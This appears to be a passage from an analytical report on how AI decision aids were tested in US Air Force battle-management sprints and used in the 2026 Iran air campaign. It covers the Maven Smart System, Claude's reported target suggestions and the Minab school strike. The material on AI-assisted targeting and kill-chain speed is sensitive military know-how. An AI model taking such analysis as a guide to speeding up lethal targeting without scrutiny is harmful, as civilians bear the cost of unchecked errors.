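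Zall describes the goal as a set of services that work "behind the glass", mostly unseen by the battle manager, and produce options that offset human biases. Mucheberger's satellite example suggests they may well do so, but the software can have biases too. If its data on satellites are more complete than its data on ships, it may favour satellites for reasons unrelated to the mission, and operators who cannot see the rejected options are unlikely to notice.

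Software can also shorten the list of plans by simulating each one before anyone sees it. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes ongoing US Army work to let commanders explore courses of action by simulation during live operations. A simulation could reject a plan in which a bomber runs out of fuel, so the operator would not have to do the arithmetic. It would reject the plan that uses the infrared weapon only if the simulation included clouds.

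### 97% for the best tool and 48% for people

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, participants from the United States, Canada and Britain developed complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

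Ohlund also called the machine's recommendations "up to 90% faster", which does not fit those times. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves 1.9 minutes, and getting below one minute requires a cut of about 95%. The 90% may refer to a different tool or an easier problem. It is a smaller benefit than the other figures imply, so it does not exaggerate the software's speed, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact numbers.

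A bigger problem is that the Air Force compared the best tool with typical people. Seven teams built tools, and some of the best one's lead may be luck. If all seven tools were equally good, with 80% of their plans sound, and the Air Force graded 30 plans from each, the best would score about 89% on average. A fair comparison would use the typical tool or the best crew, or retest the winning tool on new problems.

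The Air Force has not published the number of plans it graded. If the 48% represented 12 sound plans out of 25, for example, the 95% confidence interval would be about 28% to 69%. That is still well below 97%, so a small sample alone would probably not explain the gap.

The test conditions explain more of the software's advantage. In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund said that the organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training. The operators had an hour to solve problems involving land, sea, space and cyber forces, though most had experience only of air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but Ohlund said that people under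 pressure forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the computer did not forget.

This is an advantage for the software, and it would matter in a war involving unfamiliar forces. But it means the 48% doesn't measure how well battle managers do their normal job. Testing specialists on familiar problems, or giving the same operators a simple searchable database of the weapons data, would be more informative. If the database raised their score to 80%, much of the gap would have come from memory rather than planning.

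The under-a-minute figure also excludes preparation. The developers of the 97% tool had put all the data in a consistent format, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. If that took one person eight hours and the tool then solved 20 problems, the preparation would come to 24 minutes per problem, more than the 19 minutes it took people to plan by hand. An air force could accept this because time is scarcer during a battle than before it, but it would have to repeat some of the work whenever the guidance or the available weapons changed.

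The Air Force has not said who judged the plans, or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. This matters because "viable" is partly a matter of opinion. A judge may prefer a machine's neatly formatted plan to a hurried human one with the same tactics, or may grade the machine's more harshly out of distrust. The usual precaution is to put all the plans in the same format, remove any sign of who wrote them and have two people grade each one separately.

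Viable plans could also still need work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her team a good starting point. The machine's one-minute time does not include the time her team then spent improving a plan, which is also part of the decision.

Weather was mostly missing because the simulation could not fully represent it. Staff instead announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. That tests whether a crew can respond to bad weather, but it is a weak test of whether software will notice that cloud makes a weapon unsuitable, the kind of error Claude reported from DASH 2. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. This is encouraging, though a plan with no invented content can still be wrong.

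In November 2025 the same squadron ran an experiment with tools closer to operational use, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. The experiment added weather, scarcer weapons and closed air bases (DefenseScoop's *Latest Air Force capstone tests AI, joint integration for battle management*). The squadron's commander said AI support made decisions faster and more accurate, but gave no figures to compare with the 97%.

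The strongest reason for caution is that the 97% figure is for software working alone. DASH 3 showed that a well-prepared tool can write better plans than inexperienced people in a hurry, which is useful. It did not show how good the final decisions were when people and the tool worked together, even though Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use or meant to replace human planners. Writing the plan is also only one of the 13 battle-management steps.

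### Linking three tools together

The Air Force linked several steps in May 2026 at a larger event called the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or MASH. Each simulation used three tools from different companies, one for each function tested in the earlier sprints. An "orchestrator" built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between the tools, and operators saw the same interface regardless of which companies' software was running.

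Errors can compound when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90% of the time, and a mistake at any stage spoils the result, the final plan is sound only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The figure rises to 91% if each tool is right 97% of the time, and falls to 34% at the 70% that one company achieved in DASH 2. An operator who checks the output after each stage can stop errors from spreading, but three checks take longer than one. The real figures could be better if a later tool exposes an earlier mistake, such as by finding that no available weapon can carry out the proposed action.

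The clearest figure from MASH comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could complete five or six with the tool (Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). That is a smaller improvement than any of the speed-ups reported for DASH 2, but a more useful measure because it seems to cover the whole team's work on a task. However, it comes from a single crew that had a week's practice between the two attempts. Elizabeth Frost, who led the laboratory's part of the event, reported a marked rise in the number and quality of plans in the second week, which either better software or more experienced operators could have caused.

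Ohlund said that the data analysis was continuing and that early trends strongly resembled previous results (DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The event's main achievement was technical. If tools from competing companies can exchange data, the Air Force can replace a weak one without rebuilding the rest. It would then need to retest the whole chain, because a tool that works well with one product may process another's output incorrectly.

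The next round took place in July 2026, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, and the Air Force reported on it in September. A Space Force officer led a crew of Space Force and Air Force operators through scenarios in which the rules of engagement changed as they worked. The organisers used software to score runs with and without the tools in real time, so that developers and operators could see the effect immediately (Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). Quick feedback speeds up development, but it can also lead developers to improve the score instead of the decisions, so a final test should include measures they have not seen.

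According to Frost, the July event showed that good teaming leaves operators with more spare mental capacity. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, mentions workload data gathered during the exercise, and the laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing also collected such data in DASH 2. The Air Force has released no workload scores from either round. Frost's claim is plausible, since the tools did calculations that operators would otherwise have done. But the operators also had to check the machine's work, and without the scores nobody outside the programme can tell whether their total workload fell.

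Ohlund wants future sprints to present ambiguous problems in which operators weigh trade-offs and no answer is perfect. That would be more realistic and test judgement better than the earlier rounds did. It would also make the share of valid plans a poorer measure, because reasonable experts would disagree more often about whether a plan is valid. The organisers would need to play the plans out against an active opponent and count each side's losses.

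### Measuring what the team gains

An older naval study did something like this. Madden and Siegel's *Evaluations of Operational Decision Aids* tested software that helped planners control a naval force's emissions, such as radar signals, which can reveal ships to an attacker. It compared plans made with and without the aid by how much of the force remained after an enemy air strike. The aid appeared to increase the value of the surviving force by 25%. This result depends on how realistically the researchers modelled the strike, but a commander can learn far more from it than from how long a plan took to make.

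Other experiments suggest that a good tool does not necessarily improve a team's performance. *Supporting dynamic change detection* randomly assigned 51 students to defend a simulated warship against aircraft, with or without a tool that logged changes on the radar display. The tool made them more likely to miss changes and increased their perceived workload. It helped only in a separate test where spotting changes was the sole task. The participants were students rather than battle managers, but DASH operators also had to divide their attention between a new tool and everything else on their screens.

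In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), all-human teams did better than teams with an AI member, especially on harder tasks. A human expert controlled the "AI", so weak software cannot explain the result. More likely, people coordinated less well with a teammate they took for a machine, or the expert could not communicate normally while playing the part. The task was physical control, whereas in planning a person can consider a written proposal before responding. The DASH tasks are closer to the option generation studied in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, where Endsley and Kaber found that people and a computer did worse when they generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

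A trial to measure the gain from teaming would need at least three conditions: crews with their normal tools, the AI tool by itself, and crews with the AI tool. A fourth condition, in which crews used ordinary software such as a searchable database, would show how much of the gain requires AI. Every crew would work in each condition that involves people, on different but equally hard problems, and in an order that varied between crews. The main measure would be the share of problems for which a sound plan was ordered in time. The gain from teaming would be the score of crews with the AI tool minus the higher of two scores, that of crews with their normal tools and that of the AI by itself.

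To measure automation bias directly, the organisers should also plant some flawed plans among the tool's proposals, such as using an infrared weapon on a cloudy day, and record how many the crews accept. It would also be worth varying pace and difficulty separately, because a tool might help when problems are hard but arrive slowly, and hinder when the operator has no time to check its work. Fan, McNeese and colleagues varied the two separately in *Human-Agent Collaboration for Time Stressed Multi-Context Decision Making*, an experiment with US Army officer cadets on AI agents as teammates and decision aids.

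Such a trial would be larger than the sprints but feasible. Researchers would need about 200 decisions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sound decisions from 80% to 90%. At 20 problems an hour, that is ten one-hour runs per condition, or 40 runs for all four. In practice they would need somewhat more, because decisions by the same crew tend to be similar. Two weeks would be enough if the organisers tested one or two tools instead of seven and stopped developers from changing the software once the trial began.

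## AI tools in the 2026 air campaign, Operation Epic Fury

Combat can show how AI tools perform against a real enemy, which the DASH sprints could not, but nobody can fight the same battle again without the AI for comparison. The most recent case is Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 alongside Israeli strikes. It started with the largest assembly of US airpower since 2003, including nearly 300 fighters and 20 bombers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *March/April 2026* issue. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days (Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026)).

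### The tool that "saved a lot of aircraft"

The strongest claim of benefit came from Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who told senators on 12 May that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft". His crews fly MQ-9 Reaper drones from ground control stations. The official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the United States Special Operations Command* (2026), gives the fullest account of what the tool did.

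On the first day of the war, a small team that Conley had set up for a different purpose realised that Reapers and other aircraft were in danger. Top-secret, national-level intelligence could be used to warn their crews, but people first had to produce a version at the lower "secret" level and send it to a cockpit or control station, which took 20 to 30 minutes. The team used AI "bots" to do both jobs, and the information reached crews two to three seconds after a detection. Conley did not say which sensors supplied the data or what kind of AI the bots used.

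The tool therefore passed on information automatically and left the crew to decide whether to turn away. Conley said it put humans "on the loop", but nobody can read a message and stop it within three seconds, so in practice the intelligence staff were out of the loop for each warning. That seems reasonable, because missing a warning can lead to the loss of an aircraft, while a false one usually causes a detour. A more awkward risk is that the bots might leave in a detail that reveals a secret source.

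The time saved matters because a drone cruising at 90 metres a second covers 108 kilometres in 20 minutes but only 270 metres in three seconds. Under the old process, a crew could have flown within range of a mobile missile launcher well before the warning arrived.

It is less clear when the tool began working. Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) says the command had used it since the first day, but the transcript says only that the team recognised the danger then. Conley credited the tool with saving aircraft over "the last 60 days", which, if exact, means since 13 March, about two weeks into the war. Either date would be very quick for military software and would have left little time for testing. The article also refers to nine crew members operating the bots, probably a mishearing of "an MQ-9 crew" in the transcript.

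Conley said he had data to support the claim but gave no number, and Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had asked the question, moved on to the next witness. In his written testimony, *Statement for the Record* (2026), Conley acknowledges combat losses of MQ-9s but does not mention aircraft saved. No public count or independent assessment appears to support the claim. Conley was also asking the senators for modernisation money, so he had a reason to present the tool favourably.

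The known losses also do not show whether the warnings helped, because losses without them might have been much worse or about the same. Air Force Times reported that by mid-May hostile fire had brought down an F-15E and an A-10, Iran had reportedly destroyed some 24 Reapers, and an F-35A had suffered severe damage.

A save of this kind is harder to confirm than one by the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance, because a missile site that a crew avoids might not have fired anyway. Suppose Conley's data show that crews changed course 200 times after a warning. The tool saved 40 aircraft if one in five would otherwise have been shot down, but only two if the true figure was one in a hundred. The log would be the same in both cases, although "a lot" would be accurate only in the first.

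### From detection to strike order in the Maven Smart System

Planners used a much larger tool, the Maven Smart System, to choose what to attack. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. The system's main contractor is the data company Palantir. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the system to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons.

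CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how operators use the system to find and strike targets. Image-recognition software scans satellite pictures and drone video and draws a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst confirms or rejects each one. A user then selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, based on time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same system. In 2024, the version used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

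People therefore confirm the label, select the target, choose the weapon and give the order. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote during the war that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). In the terms used earlier, Maven is highly automated in acquiring and analysing information, while its ranked list of weapons is at about level 3 or 4. CSIS based its account on public demonstrations and company documents, so wartime staff may have worked differently.

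Confirming the label should involve more than a glance at the yellow box, because Maven can misidentify objects. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that imagery and initial intelligence are "just the start" of developing a target. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. The software has probably improved since, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy in 2026.

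Maven also includes language models, which can summarise intelligence reports, look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. At the start of the war, the language model in use was Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work described in either account was done by Claude rather than by people or other software without a record of what the model proposed and what analysts did with it.

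### Speed, volume and military effect

The published figures for Maven mostly describe how fast people planned or how much they used the system.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven | Volume of strikes | How many were already on target lists before the war |
| 20 staff matching a cell of more than 2,000 | Staff in exercises in 2023–24, compared with the 2003 Iraq war | Accuracy, and the pressures of a real war |
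| Fivefold gain in targeting speed from language models | One unnamed official's estimate | Start and end points of the timing |
| 89% rise in classified use | Month-to-month activity during the war | Whether the output was any good |
| 20 billion tokens in a day at the peak | Amount of text the language models handled | Whether anyone needed it |

When Breaking Defense asked what this activity had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from Iran. Al-Monitor (2026), a Middle East news site, reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on Maven's performance in the war.

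Needing fewer staff is a benefit only if the remaining people still have time to think. If 2,000 people worked around the clock for a day on 1,000 targets, they could spend 48 person-hours on each, while 20 people could spend less than half an hour. A smaller staff can therefore match the output of a larger one and still check much less. These figures are illustrative, because Central Command has not published the size of its wartime staff and analysts had presumably studied many of the targets beforehand.

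Software could also have given people more time to check targets. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such tools analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 hours got three hours of analysis. If software did all the gathering, a commander could have the same staff analyse each target for 100 hours, or analyse 33 times as many targets for three hours each, which would be much faster but would give each target no more scrutiny than before.

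Conley made a broader claim about the speed of another tool, which processes drone video, in his written statement than in his spoken testimony. He wrote that it cut the time from detection to engagement from hours to seconds, but when he testified, he said the seconds were the time needed to spread information among intelligence analysts. The spoken version is more believable, since an engagement also requires someone to identify the target and get permission to attack.

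Planning speed may not have determined the campaign's pace for long. U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 targets in the first 13 days. Together with the other totals, this implies about 420 targets a day from day 2 to day 13 and 280 a day over the last 25 days. The planners still had Maven, so the decline probably had other causes, such as fewer worthwhile targets, limited weapons supplies or the crews' need for rest.

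By July, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Yet in late November Iran was still striking US forces in the region, and the war had no decisive outcome. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The lack of a decisive outcome is not good evidence that the software failed, because a planning tool can work well even if the campaign's strategy fails. Former officials said the systems had largely done what their designers intended.

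### The strike on the school in Minab

The campaign's best-documented error came on its first day, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children, in its assessment *USIR260228a* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182. The school was next to a Revolutionary Guard base that US forces were attacking at the time, and its building had once been part of a military complex.

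Within two weeks, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States responsible, The New York Times reported. According to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error.

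Later reports explained how an old entry could have stayed on the list. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date, and two of them said the reason was "expediency" in the rush to supply targets. The warnings appeared in the software that staff used to develop targets (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's note went unseen because the systems were not connected.

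Both accounts can be true. Commanders may have seen an alert about the age of the data but not the analyst's note. The alert would have given them a reason to look again, but not the note's information about what to look for.

These findings are provisional because they come mainly from unnamed sources. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that leaders had put off ordering a standard intelligence review for months. Members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the results of its investigation (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026), but the Pentagon had not done so by late November.

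Evidence that AI caused the error is much weaker. The New York Times reported that investigators examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said that people were responsible. O'Connor mentions media reports of "an over-reliance on AI" as well as old intelligence and ignored warnings, but does not say which software people relied on or what it got wrong. Old data and the decision to bypass the alerts are therefore the best-supported causes, and any contribution from AI is unproven.

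If the reports about the alerts are right, this was also not automation bias in the usual sense, because the software raised a warning and people overrode it. That decision was more serious if alerts were rare, but the public reports do not give the proportion of entries that carried one. If it was four in five, an alert did little to distinguish the school from real military sites, and checking every flagged entry could have delayed the campaign for weeks. If it was only one in fifty, commanders could have had every flagged entry checked with little delay.

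AI could still have contributed indirectly, by allowing attacks on so many sites so quickly that nobody had time to recheck them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that only copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error". A person approving the final order would have had little chance of catching this error if the display showed only a confirmed military site. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position when their screens identified an aircraft as a missile.

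Similar software might also have prevented the strike, for instance by comparing each old entry with recent satellite pictures and holding back any site that had changed. Lewis said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so developers do not supply them. Stanley said he wanted people and machines to check each other's work, and that his office was testing its algorithms diligently.

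The campaign's friendly-fire losses are even harder to interpret. Air Force Times lists three F-15s lost to friendly fire over Kuwait. The number does not show whether software, a person or a faulty identification signal was responsible, so it should not count for or against any AI tool. Conley's warning tool might not have helped, because it was reportedly meant to keep aircraft away from Iranian threats.

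### The missing comparison and the records that could replace it

None of these claims can be tested against a matching campaign fought without the tools. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a poor comparison because the enemy, aircraft and weapons were different. Comparing early and late weeks of the 2026 war is little better, because US strikes were destroying Iran's air defences while crews were learning to avoid them. Aircraft losses would probably have fallen even without new tools.

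Errors are also hard to compare. In 1988 the crew of the US warship *Vincennes*, working without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Minab shows that terrible mistakes still happen when a force has AI, but two cases can't establish whether the tools raised or lowered the number of mistakes per thousand strikes.

For the warning tool, accidents of war may have produced a partial comparison. Links fail and messages arrive late, so some crews near a threat probably received no useful warning. If n aircraft received a prompt warning, b is the share of them that the enemy shot down, and a is the share shot down among similar aircraft without one, then

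aircraft saved ≈ n × (a − b).

If the enemy shot down 3 of 300 promptly warned aircraft and 4 of 100 others, the estimate would be 300 × (0.04 − 0.01), or nine aircraft saved. With so few losses, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0 to 27. The comparison could also make the tool look better than it was, because links may fail most often where jamming is heaviest, which is also where the defences are most dangerous. Analysts would therefore need to compare aircraft of the same type, in the same area and on the same kind of mission.

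The Air Force may already hold much of the necessary data, though most of it is probably secret.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Sortie logs, with routes and times | How many aircraft flew near threats, with and without the tool |
| Times of each detection, delivery and crew response | Whether warnings arrived early enough to use |
| Alerts that crews heeded or ignored | What happened to similar aircraft when crews made different choices |
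| False alerts | How many detours and abandoned missions the tool caused |
| Near misses, such as a radar lock or a missile that missed | How dangerous the avoided sites really were |
| Tool failures and the dates on which each unit received it | Which aircraft could serve as a comparison |

Near misses would be especially useful because they are more common than losses. If missile radars locked on to 60 of the 100 unwarned aircraft and 60 of the 300 warned ones, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. But a radar lock doesn't always lead to a shootdown, so this would be stronger evidence that crews avoided danger than of how many aircraft the tool saved.

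Evaluating Maven would require different records: which targets the software proposed and which came from people, how old the intelligence was, which proposals analysts rejected, how long each check took, and who overrode an alert. Investigators would then have to link each strike to its result, including any harm to civilians. Lewis thinks checking the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

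The Pentagon could begin with a random sample of the 13,000 targets. Analysts would check what was at each site on the day of the attack, without knowing whether software had proposed the target. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors in a sample of 300 could still mean up to about 130 wrong targets across the campaign, so a useful review would need to cover several thousand. The analysts could then compare error rates for targets proposed by software and by people, but only among sites of similar difficulty, because planners may have given the software the easier ones.
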